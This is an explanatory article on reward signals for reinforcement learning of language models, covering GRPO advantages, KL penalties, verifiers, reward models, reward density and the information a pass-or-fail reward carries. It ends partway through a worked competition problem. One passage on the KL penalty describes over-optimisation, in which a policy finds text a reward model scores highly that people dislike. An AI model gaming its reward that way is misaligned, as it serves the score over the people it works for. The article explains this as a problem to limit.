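# Reward signals for training language models by reinforcement learning: how often they arrive and what form they take

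## What is a reward signal, and how does a language model learn from it?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Researchers call the score a reward, or a reward signal. For a large language model, reinforcement learning usually comes after two other stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of a word) across a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. Both stages supply a correct next token at every position. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own answer, something outside the model scores it, and the training program adjusts the model using only that score. The reward may be a single pass-or-fail mark for several thousand tokens of reasoning.

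OpenAI first applied the method to large language models at scale with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Its rewards came from a model of human preferences. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 to reason well about mathematics using a simpler reward, from a program that checks whether the final answer is right. Both systems used scores to update the model in nearly the same way.

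### The training loop

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation in the standard vocabulary of reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. Taking the action appends that token to the text, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of token. The policy is the model being trained, which gives a probability distribution over what to write next. A rollout is one complete answer, including the reasoning.

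A round of training starts with a prompt, such as a mathematics problem. The policy writes several rollouts, which differ because it samples tokens at random. A scorer gives each rollout a reward. The training program works out which rollouts did better than expected, then changes the model's weights to make the tokens in those rollouts more probable and the tokens in the others less probable. The updated policy then writes new rollouts to new prompts. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the algorithm used in the example below, used about 144,000 questions, with 64 rollouts per question and at most 1,024 tokens per rollout. Reasoning models now write far longer answers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a range of 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens per answer for hard problems, a length that makes writing the rollouts the slowest part of training.

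### From a reward to a change in the weights

The goal is to maximise the expected reward. For a prompt x, that is the reward R of every answer y the policy might write, weighted by the probability π(y | x) that it writes it:

J = Σ π(y | x) · R(x, y), summed over all answers y

Nobody can sum over all possible answers, so the program has to estimate the slope of J from a handful of samples. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, go through the steps. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Substituting this turns the sum into an average over answers that the policy actually writes. The log-probability of a whole answer is also the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, which gives the policy gradient:

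∇J = average over rollouts of [ R · Σ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ], summed over the tokens yₜ

For each token in a rollout, the training program finds the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that token more likely, and multiplies that direction by the reward. It adds the results over the tokens, averages over the rollouts and moves the weights a small step in the resulting direction. Because the reward is only a multiplier, the program never has to differentiate it, so the reward can come from a test suite, a proof checker or a person's opinion.

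This estimate is very noisy on its own. When rewards are 0 or 1, failed rollouts also contribute nothing to the update, because their gradients are multiplied by zero. Subtracting a baseline from the reward eases both problems. The baseline is an estimate of the reward the policy would normally get on this prompt. Because the probabilities of all possible next tokens always add up to one, the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero. A baseline that does not depend on the answer therefore reduces the noise without changing the expected update. The reward minus the baseline is the advantage, which measures how much better the rollout did than expected. A positive advantage makes the rollout's tokens more likely, a negative one makes them less likely, and the size of the advantage scales the update.

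Algorithms differ mostly in where the baseline comes from. InstructGPT used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, the value model or critic, to predict at each token how much reward is still to come. The critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory. *DeepSeekMath* adds that it is hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token when only the last token receives a reward. The paper replaced PPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no critic and uses the average reward of all attempts at the same question as the baseline.

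### A worked example

Suppose the policy writes eight rollouts to one problem, and a checker gives 1 to the two that reach the right answer and 0 to the other six. GRPO computes the advantage of rollout i as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The squared distance from the mean is 0.5625 for each correct rollout and 0.0625 for each wrong one. The average over all eight rollouts is 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875 ≈ 0.433. A correct rollout therefore gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and a wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. (Code that divides by seven instead of eight when averaging the squares gives +1.62 and −0.54.) The advantages sum to zero across the group because two times 1.73 equals six times 0.58, up to rounding.

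With pass-or-fail rewards, a rollout's advantage depends only on whether it is correct and on the group's success rate p. Correct rollouts get an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and wrong ones get −√(p/(1−p)), so the rarer outcome gets the advantage with the larger magnitude. In a group of eight with one success, the success gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If there is instead one failure among seven successes, the failure gets −2.65. If all eight rollouts score the same, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the policy.

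Dividing by the standard deviation is debatable. Lambert notes that it enlarges the updates from questions that nearly every rollout gets right or nearly every rollout gets wrong, and a variant named Dr. GRPO drops it for that reason. Without the division, the example's advantages would be +0.75 and −0.25. But a lone success on a hard question would then have an advantage of 0.875 instead of 2.65, and it may be the most useful rollout in the batch. Subtracting the mean is less debatable. In principle, a rollout's baseline should not include its own reward, but leaving it out only multiplies every advantage in the group by 8/7.

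Every token of a rollout receives the same advantage. If a correct answer is 600 tokens long, all 600 get +1.73, including those in a wrong turn the model later corrected. In a failed answer, correct opening steps get −0.58, as does the mistake that ruined it. These errors in credit tend to average out over many rollouts, because useful steps appear more often in answers that succeed. Working out which parts of an answer made it succeed or fail is called the credit assignment problem, and most proposals for more frequent rewards are attempts to reduce it.

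The program may take several update steps on the same batch of rollouts, by which time the policy has changed from the one that wrote them. GRPO, like PPO, therefore divides each token's current probability by its probability when the rollout was written, and clips that ratio. Once a token with a positive advantage has become, say, 20 per cent more likely, it stops contributing to updates from that batch. The original GRPO averages over the tokens within each answer before averaging across answers, so a token in a 100-token answer counts ten times as much as one in a 1,000-token answer with the same advantage. The recipe in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) follows a later variant, DAPO, that weights all tokens in the group equally. It also discards any group that does not contain at least one right and one wrong answer.

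### The KL penalty

A policy that chases reward without restraint can drift a long way from the model it started as. The usual brake is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Training keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and maximises

expected reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

where β sets the strength of the brake. In practice the program estimates the divergence token by token from the ratio of the two models' probabilities. A token to which the policy gives probability 0.5 and the reference 0.25 costs β times log 2, or about 0.69β. PPO-style training subtracts this cost from the reward at each token. GRPO leaves the reward alone and adds a KL term to the training objective directly; *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04.

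When the reward comes from a trained model, the penalty helps limit over-optimisation, in which the policy finds text that the reward model scores highly but people do not like. OpenAI added it to InstructGPT for this reason. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model saw during its own training, where its scores are most trustworthy. Over-optimisation is less of a concern when a program checks the answer against a known solution, and many recipes for reasoning models now omit the penalty. *Reasoning Curriculum* omits it to encourage exploration. Shen and colleagues say DAPO omits it because long reasoning training is supposed to move the policy far from where it began.

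### Where the score comes from

Yang and colleagues sort rewards into three groups by source: rules that a program can check, models trained on preference data, and language models acting as judges.

The checking program is called a verifier. For code, it runs a test suite. For mathematics, it typically parses the final answer into a symbolic expression, simplifies it, and returns 1 if it is equivalent to the reference solution and 0 if it is not. Verifiers can still be wrong, mostly because they reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, using 750 answers to 250 problems whose answers are hard to check. One widely available rule-based checker accepted only 10.1 per cent of the correct answers and 0.3 per cent of the wrong ones. A better one accepted 68.4 per cent of the correct answers and none of the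 wrong ones. A trained reward model with a lenient cut-off accepted 91.7 per cent of the correct answers but also 46.4 per cent of the wrong ones. These figures overstate how often a verifier fails on ordinary mathematics, because many of the problems were included for being hard on checkers. They are more useful as evidence that rule-based checkers tend to be too strict and reward models too lenient.

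Most requests have no reference solution. For these, developers train a reward model to predict what people would prefer. It is usually a language model whose final layer, the one that produces next-token predictions, has given way to a layer that outputs a single number after reading the prompt and the answer. The training data are comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to put a number on either. The Bradley–Terry formula connects the two. If the model scores a preferred answer r₁ and a rejected one r₂, the predicted probability of that preference is

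P(first preferred to second) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If two answers have equal scores, the model gives each a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73 per cent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88 per cent. Training minimises −log σ(r₁ − r₂) over all the comparisons, where r₁ is the preferred answer's score and r₂ the rejected answer's. This raises the scores of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, with the strongest effect on pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round.

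For InstructGPT, OpenAI had labellers rank between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the labellers agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. In a test that split the labellers into five groups, reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from with 72.4 per cent accuracy and those of the held-out group with 69.6 per cent. The reward model was therefore about as good at predicting a labeller's choice as another labeller would have been, which still makes it a fairly noisy guide. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding five points to every score would not change it, and a score of 3.2 has no meaning on its own. This suits GRPO, which subtracts the mean score of each group of answers anyway.

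A language model can also act as the judge, with or without special training. The developer prompts it to rate an answer, perhaps against a rubric (a written list of criteria), and takes the reward from its response. Judges can handle almost any task, but Yang and colleagues list known weaknesses, including a preference for longer answers and sensitivity to the order in which the judge sees the answers.

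### Density, resolution and representation

A designer can choose three properties of a reward signal more or less separately, whatever the signal's source. Density is how many scores one rollout receives. A sparse reward arrives once, at the end, and a dense reward arrives at every reasoning step or token. Resolution is how many values a single score can take, which is two for a binary reward and many for a graded one. Representation is the form of the feedback, which may be one number (a scalar), several numbers (a vector) or model-generated text.

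Research papers often conflate the form of a reward with how often it arrives. Tao and colleagues call a verifier's 0 or 1 "sparse" and a reward model's score "dense", though both arrive once per answer and cover all of it. Yang and colleagues call both sparse, because every step before the last earns zero. Using a different term doesn't always make the distinction clearer. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey that separates reward format from granularity, explains granularity as a "level of resolution", by which it means whether whole answers or individual steps are scored.

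The resolution of a reward and how often it arrives affect learning differently. If the eight rollouts are scored from 0 to 100 instead of pass or fail, the six failures may get different scores, so a near miss can get a higher advantage than a hopeless attempt. But all 600 tokens of an answer still share one advantage, so the credit assignment problem is just as large. If each reasoning step instead gets its own pass-or-fail mark, the program can treat a good opening and a later slip differently, even though the marks are no finer. An experiment that replaces a verifier with a reward model therefore provides evidence about the effects of resolution and of which answers the scorer gets wrong, but little evidence about whether models learn better from feedback on every step.

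| Signal | Density | Resolution | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier checking a final answer | Sparse: one per answer | Binary | Scalar |
| Overlap with a reference answer | Sparse: one per answer | Graded | Scalar |
| Reward model trained on comparisons | Sparse: one per answer | Graded | Scalar |
| Right-or-wrong mark on each reasoning step | Dense: one per step | Binary | Scalar |
| Process reward model giving each step a probability of being right | Dense: one per step | Graded | Scalar |
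| Teacher model scoring each token | Dense: one per token | Graded | Scalar |
| Separate marks for accuracy, safety and style | Sparse: one set per answer | Binary or graded | Vector |
| Judge's written critique ending in a mark out of ten | Sparse: one per answer | Graded | Generative |

The overlap scores in the second row are common in practice. Verma (2026) uses two of them in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of small training runs. F1 measures how many words a search agent's answer shares with the reference, and intersection over union measures how well a box drawn around an object in a picture matches the correct box. A program computes both scores by comparing the output with a known solution, as a verifier does, so a checkable reward doesn't have to be binary.

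Density describes the rewards, but the advantages, the numbers that multiply each token's gradient, can follow a different pattern. PPO's critic turns one reward at the end into a different advantage for every token, but those differences come from the critic's predictions, and the scorer still gives only one score. The KL penalty also applies at every token, but it measures distance from the reference model, regardless of whether the answer is right. When rewards are dense, GRPO needs a different formula. *DeepSeekMath* pools the step scores from all the rollouts in a group, normalises them together, and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end of the answer, so earlier tokens are also credited or penalised for later steps.

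## How much information does a pass-or-fail reward carry?

A verifier returns one of two values, pass or fail, for an answer that may be tens of thousands of tokens long. According to information theory, a model can learn at most one bit per rollout from this reward. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose outcomes are equally likely. Researchers have drawn two different conclusions from this limit: that reinforcement learning needs to change very little in a model, and that it wastes computing power.

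### The one-bit limit

In supervised fine-tuning, the example answer comes from outside the model, so every token can carry new information. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates the rollout itself. The training program has the policy's weights and could reproduce the rollout exactly from the same random numbers. By this argument, the reward is the only information the program could not have computed itself.

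John Schulman, the lead author of the PPO algorithm, gives a formal version in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). The update from one rollout is a product, G = S · A. S is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the rollout more likely, and A is the advantage. Given the history of training, S depends only on the policy and on chance, so anything the update reveals about the reward function R has to come through A:

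I(G; R | history) ≤ H(A)

The left side is the mutual information, or how much seeing the update would reduce uncertainty about what earns a reward. The right side is the entropy of the advantage, or the average surprise in its value. An advantage with B distinguishable values has an entropy of at most log₂ B bits, so two values give at most one bit, whatever the model's size or the answer's length. A score from 0 to 100 could in principle carry 6.7 bits.

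How close a binary reward comes to one bit depends on the pass rate p, the share of rollouts that succeed:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a pass rate of 50 per cent, the reward carries an average of 1 bit per rollout. At 10 per cent it carries 0.47 bits, at 1 per cent 0.08 bits and at 0.1 per cent 0.011 bits. The formula is symmetrical, so a model that passes 99 per cent of the time also gets 0.08 bits per rollout. These averages combine successes and failures, which can carry very different amounts of information. At a 1 per cent pass rate, a success carries 6.6 bits, but 99 rollouts in 100 fail, and each failure carries only 0.014 bits.

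Comparing rollouts within a group, as GRPO does, does not raise the limit on how much information each reward carries. At a 25 per cent pass rate, each pass-or-fail reward carries at most 0.81 bits, so a group of eight supplies at most 8 × 0.81 ≈ 6.5 bits.

Entropy is also only an upper limit on the information a reward carries. A verifier that marked answers at random would produce one bit of entropy per rollout but no information about which answers were correct. A verifier that gives the wrong mark one time in ten can convey at most 0.53 bits per rollout.

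Schulman restricts the claim to policy gradient methods. An algorithm that also trained the model to predict its environment's responses could learn much more from each episode, because those responses, like the reward, come from outside the model.

Supervised learning can provide much more information. If the model gave the correct next token a probability of p, seeing that token provides −log₂ p bits. According to Thinking Machines, this usually averages around one bit per token for language models, so an example answer of 1,000 tokens provides roughly 1,000 bits, compared with at most one from a verifier.

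### A prediction about adapters

Schulman used the limit to predict how much of a model has to change during reinforcement learning. The test relies on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to each weight matrix. The inner dimension shared by the two thin matrices is called the rank. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, LoRA at rank 1 trains 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

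One of the experiments used about 10,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, with 32 rollouts per problem. At no more than one bit per reward, the 320,000 rollouts provided at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, has 3 million parameters. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found in earlier experiments that networks can store about two bits per parameter, so the adapter can hold roughly 6 million bits. At about one bit per token, 10,000 example answers of 1,000 tokens each would contain about 10 million bits, which is more than the adapter can hold.

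The results matched the argument's prediction. On MATH and on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, training rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as training every weight. In a larger experiment with Qwen3-8B, the learning curves for different ranks and for full training were almost identical, and both kinds of training led the model to backtrack and check its own work. In supervised training, by contrast, low-rank adapters fell behind once the dataset exceeded their capacity.

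Thinking Machines applies the same argument to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. Its training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question. Those 5.3 million rollouts provided at most 5.3 million bits, and Schulman predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the result. Hugging Face has since adopted the advice. Its *TRL documentation*, a guide to a widely used training library, recommends smaller ranks for reinforcement learning on the ground that each episode yields about one bit.

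The rank-1 result is a fairly weak test of the information argument, though. The adapter had nearly ten times as many parameters as the training run had bits, so it would have succeeded even if the estimate of bits had been several times too low. It would also have succeeded if reinforcement learning only makes small adjustments to skills the model already has, for reasons unrelated to the number of bits in the reward.

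### Updates of a few bytes

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained far fewer numbers than a rank-1 update requires. Their method, TinyLoRA, breaks each frozen weight matrix into its main directions, fixes random ways of recombining the strongest two, and trains only a short list of numbers that sets how much of each recombination to add. Many layers can share one list, so the total can be as low as one trained number.

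Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on GSM8K with GRPO and an exact-match reward, improved from 76 per cent accuracy to 91 per cent with 13 trained parameters and 95 per cent with 120. With one parameter, it gained about 4 points. Supervised training on example solutions reached 83 per cent with 13 parameters and 84 per cent with 120, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

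The 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The run made three passes through 7,500 problems with four rollouts per problem, so the rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits. The update that produced most of the improvement was therefore over 400 times smaller than that maximum. Reconstructing the changed model from the 208 bits also requires the original model and the fixed random matrices. The number of rollouts evidently gives only a very loose idea of how much information a model needs to learn.

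Morris and colleagues attribute the gap between the two methods to how easily each separates signal from noise. Features of an answer that affect its success correlate with the reward, so they accumulate over many fresh samples, while other features cancel out. An example solution doesn't mark which of its features matter, so a model trained to imitate it has to fit the choice of words as well as the method, and a 13-parameter update is too small to hold both.

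Part of the rise from 76 per cent could come from presenting answers in the expected form, because the same untrained model scored 88.2 per cent on GSM8K under the settings of a second experiment. That experiment used harder training problems and is better evidence. Average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3 per cent to 50.1 per cent with 13 trainable parameters and 53.2 per cent with 196, compared with 55.2 per cent when every weight was trainable. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and training mostly changed the style of its answers, for instance by making them longer.

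The effect, which was tested only on mathematical tasks, also varies by model. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five parameters. Qwen models generally needed about a tenth as many parameters as Llama to reach the same performance, perhaps because Qwen's pre-training data included similar problems.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), however, found in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* that a tiny adapter was not enough. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, which averaged 40.5 per cent both before training and after training with a rank-1 adapter. The average was 43.9 per cent with a rank-16 adapter, 42.5 per cent with rank 32 and 44.9 per cent with full training. They conclude that reinforcement learning needs a minimum amount of trainable capacity.

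But they used the same learning rate for full training and for the adapters, and the only alternatives they tried were lower. Thinking Machines found that adapters need a rate about ten times higher than full training does, so the rank-1 adapter may just have learned too slowly. Also, the starting model had already learned to write long chains of reasoning, which would leave less to gain from a change of style.

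In a newer comparison, *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on difficult mathematics problems and got 79.3 per cent accuracy at rank 1, 73.1 per cent at rank 64 and 4.7 per cent at rank 128. A shortage of capacity cannot explain the collapse at rank 128, because a higher rank adds parameters. Kazakov and Javat attribute it to unstable optimisation under their combination of batch size, learning-rate schedule and number of updates, and note that high-rank adapters did not collapse in Schulman's experiments. Results like these make it risky to infer how much information a reward carries from the rank that works best.

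### Do denser rewards need larger adapters?

If the number of bits in the reward determined the capacity a model needs, scoring every step or every token should require a higher LoRA rank. Gernitis tested this in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (2026), a Stanford course report, by training Qwen3-1.7B on MATH with GRPO and changing only the reward. The first reward was a pass-or-fail mark for the final answer, the second came from a process reward model that scored each line of reasoning, and the third came from a larger model, Qwen3-8B, that scored every token. Gernitis ran each reward at five ranks and with full training, three times each, for 54 runs in total.

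| Trainable part | Outcome reward | Step reward (at its peak) | Token reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 55.0% | 46.7% | 42.7% |
| Rank 4 | 46.7% | 50.0% | 40.7% |
| Rank 16 | 52.7% | 45.7% | 45.0% |
| Rank 64 | 53.7% | 48.3% | 44.0% |
| Rank 256 | 54.7% | 51.0% | 43.0% |
| All weights | 55.3% | 48.3% | 42.0% |

The untrained model scored 37.5 per cent. Accuracy doesn't rise steadily with rank in any column, and rank 1 does about as well as full training in all three. For the step reward, the table gives peak accuracy, because accuracy later fell to zero at every rank and in full training. Gernitis traces that collapse to the way the program added up step scores, which inflated the advantage when the model wrote more steps. The model eventually wrote steps until it ran out of room to give an answer.

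With 100 test problems, the margin of error is around 5 points, which is too large to detect a modest effect of rank. The runs were also short, at 100 steps of 16 rollouts with at most 1,536 tokens per rollout, so the teacher scored no more than 2.5 million tokens in each. An adapter with a million parameters could hold about 2 million bits, and possibly no reward in the experiment required much of a rank-1 adapter's capacity.

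Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, provide stronger evidence on token-level rewards. They trained a teacher with ordinary LoRA and a verifier, then had it score every token written by a student that trained only a TinyLoRA adapter. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the students kept 84 to 97 per cent of their teachers' performance, with updates that were on average 14,796 times more compressible. In mathematics, training the small adapter on teacher scores also gave rewards about 10 per cent higher than training it directly on the verifier for the same number of steps. So a much denser signal can fit into a very small update, perhaps because thousands of token scores largely repeat one another or steer the model towards the same simple change.

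### The pessimistic reading

A small information requirement can make training cheaper, but it also means that reinforcement learning uses a lot of computing power for each bit, as the philosopher Toby Ord argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Early in pre-training, a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can learn at most about 16 bits per token. Ord estimates that about 3 bits remain once the model has learned which tokens are likely in context. A reasoning rollout of more than 10,000 tokens yields at most one bit, or less than 0.0001 bits per token. An agent working on a long software task might write a million tokens before a test suite shows whether it succeeded. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information than pre-training for the same amount of training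 time.

The writer and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in an essay on the site of the Dwarkesh Podcast, adds that long rollouts are only half the problem:

bits per unit of computation = samples per unit of computation × bits per sample

Ord's calculation is mainly about the first factor. Patel concentrates on the second, and compares the two kinds of training on a one-token answer. A model that knows nothing gives the right token a probability of 1 in 100,000. Showing it the right token provides 16.6 bits. Marking its guess right or wrong provides only 0.00018 bits on average, since the guess is almost certainly wrong. By Patel's formulas, the two methods provide equal information at a pass rate of 50 per cent, and reinforcement learning provides more above that.

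That last part comes from comparing the surprise of one particular answer with the average surprise of a mark. Knowing the right answer also tells you whether a guess was right, so on average it provides at least as much information as a mark on the same guess. This correction strengthens Patel's main point, which is about low pass rates. If each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes roughly the same amount of computation, a model spends most of its training at pass rates where marks carry almost no information.

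In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described learning from a final reward as "sucking supervision through a straw". He was complaining partly about how little information the reward carries and partly about the credit assignment problem, which would remain even if the reward carried more bits.

Ord's ratio compares the information available from the two methods, but a model stores only some of what is available in pre-training. Ord supports the 3-bit figure by noting that GPT-4 has about 3 bits of storage per token of training data, but this assumes 30 bits for each of roughly a trillion parameters. At two bits per parameter, the storage would be 0.2 bits per token. In the Karpathy interview, Patel puts the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 at 0.07 bits of weights per training token, counting all 16 bits of each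 parameter. At two bits per parameter, that falls to about 0.01. This is still about 100 times the 0.0001 bits per token that a 10,000-token rollout can supply, compared with 30,000 times for the 3-bit figure.

### Few bits about the right thing

Both pessimists, Ord and Patel, concede that some bits are more valuable than others. Ord notes that pre-training teaches a model to predict details hardly anyone needs, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. Patel accepts that the bits from reinforcement learning are "very important" because they concern the task itself.

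This concession makes the comparison much weaker. Next-token prediction corrects the model on everything in the text, and most of those corrections push the weights in directions unrelated to whether the model can solve a given problem. A verifier's mark depends only on whether the answer was right. For a model that can already do most of what a task requires, a little information about success can be more useful than a lot of information about wording.

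Training can compute a loss on every token without receiving new information on every token. Suppose a developer keeps only the policy's correct rollouts and fine-tunes on them as if they were example answers. The program computes a loss at every position, as in any supervised training, but the update is the policy gradient with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline. The only outside information is still which rollouts passed.

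Patel replies that these valuable bits are available only in a small range of pass rates. This is a serious objection to training a language model from scratch by reinforcement learning, because the model would need a huge number of bits to learn grammar, facts and reasoning. In practice, pre-training raises the pass rate first, and reinforcement learning takes over when the model already succeeds some of the time.

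Ord also worries about breadth, because he expects reinforcement learning to produce great depth in the areas that developers choose to train on and fewer unplanned gains elsewhere. Pre-training on a vast range of human writing improved models at thousands of things nobody had aimed for, whereas DeepMind's early game-playing agents became superhuman at one Atari game and usually got worse at learning the next. The narrowness of the rewards explains the expected lack of breadth more naturally than the number of bits in them, since even a million marks on mathematics problems would give a model feedback only on mathematics.

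### What the count predicts about learning speed

A limit on information does not directly determine how many training steps a model needs. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one option out of a million, provided the learner can already tell the options apart. If a pre-trained model already has several ways of approaching a problem and only needs to use the best one more often, a few hundred well-chosen bits could be enough. The reward determines whether to make an attempt more or less likely, and the gradient specifies how to adjust each of the model's weights to do so.

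A reward signal with more scores does not necessarily raise accuracy more, as Gernitis's runs show. The outcome reward supplied at most 1,600 bits over all of training and raised accuracy from 37.5 per cent to around 52 per cent. The token reward supplied up to 2.5 million scores and raised it to 43 per cent. The verifier checked whether answers were right, while the token scores measured how closely the student's writing resembled the teacher's. The setup put the token reward at some disadvantage, because the teacher's answers averaged 3,200 tokens and the student was limited to 1,536. Thinking Machines has also measured large speed-ups from token-level teacher scores in other experiments.

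The number of bits needed to write down an update is a more dependable guide to overfitting. Zhu and colleagues use it to prove a limit on how far a model's average reward on new questions can fall below its average on the training questions. For a 208-bit update and 7,500 training questions, the gap is at most about 10 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, if the training score comes from many samples per question. For a rank-1 adapter with 3 million 16-bit parameters, the limit is several thousand points, which is uninformative because the gap can't exceed 100 points.

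As Thinking Machines notes, a starting model that never earns a reward gets no bits of information and will not learn anything, however much computing power the developer uses to generate more rollouts.

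## When does a pass-or-fail reward stop teaching, and do graded scores help?

Under GRPO, a group whose rollouts all get the same pass-or-fail mark has no effect on the policy, because every advantage is zero. Developers can choose problems or a starting model that will produce some successes, or use a score that distinguishes one failure from another. Graded scores have helped most where successes were too rare to learn from. Where the model already succeeds fairly often, they have mostly brought no lasting gain in controlled comparisons, and have sometimes made results worse.

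### Groups with no signal

If the policy solves a problem with probability p, all G rollouts in a group get the same mark with probability

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

At a pass rate of 1 per cent, 16 rollouts all fail 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 85 per cent of the time.

| Pass rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 93.8% |
| 1% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |
| 10% | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
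| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The formula is symmetrical, so a problem the model solves 99 per cent of the time wastes as many groups as one it solves 1 per cent of the time. A low pass rate slows learning without stopping it. At 1 per cent, about 15 of every 100 groups of 16 attempts contain a success, and a lone success gets a large advantage of √15 ≈ 3.87.

Groups with identical marks are common. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, had the small model Qwen3-1.7B attempt each of 37,970 mathematics problems eight times before training. It was right every time or wrong every time on 51.4 per cent of the problems.

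When a group's attempts are all right or all wrong, it still moves the policy if training includes a KL penalty, but only back towards the reference model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) shows this with 190 problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got right every time or wrong every time in 512 attempts. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation across training checkpoints of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct rollout and a model's relative performance. Weaker checkpoints would have more of these problems anyway, so the correlation is poor evidence that the missing signal caused their lower performance.

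### Getting more out of binary marks

If a model passes a problem with probability p, the variance of a binary reward is p(1 − p). This is highest at a pass rate of 50 per cent, so many developers choose problems of middling difficulty. They can measure pass rates once, before training, and drop problems the model almost always passes or fails, but the selection goes out of date as the model improves. Koyluoglu cites a training run for search agents in which about 20 per cent of queries went from giving no signal to giving some. DAPO keeps up with the model by discarding groups of answers that all get the same mark, but it has to generate replacements until the batch is full. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes several compromises, such as estimating a problem's pass rate from a few trial rollouts.

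Koyluoglu tries to predict which problems will produce mixed results. The method sorts problems into nine bins by how many of eight attempts the untrained model got right. It keeps a running estimate of how much rewards vary in each bin, draws mostly from the bins where they vary most, and occasionally returns to neglected ones. The best accuracy was 42.9 per cent, compared with 41.6 per cent for random selection and 37.5 per cent before training. Selecting problems once in advance achieved half to two thirds of the 1.3-point gain over random selection. The savings in computation are more impressive than that gain, since DAPO needed 2.1 times as many rollouts to reach the same accuracy.

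Other methods change how the program uses the marks. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) replaces the group mean with a fixed baseline of 0.5, which is equivalent to giving every success an advantage of +1 and every failure −1. When every answer in a group fails, the update then makes them all less likely but contains no information about what the model should write instead.

Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, divide each reward's difference from the group mean by that mean instead of by the standard deviation. A lone success among 16 rollouts then gets an advantage of 15 instead of 3.87, which shifts training towards hard problems. They also tested the method on image classification, where they could compare it with ordinary supervised training. When pass rates started very low, the standard policy gradient made little progress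 even with 1,024 samples per image, while their method came close to supervised training when given enough samples. The rare successes were evidently useful for training, but the standard method gave them too little weight. The new method still skips any group without a success.

For problems the model never solves, a developer can first fine-tune it on example answers to raise the pass rate above zero, or give partial credit for failed attempts.

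### Partial credit on a competition problem

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches to find out how much reinforcement learning depends on coverage, the condition that the starting model already gives good answers a non-negligible probability.

They used one problem from the 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. The task is to count the pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factorises into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51, but both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117.

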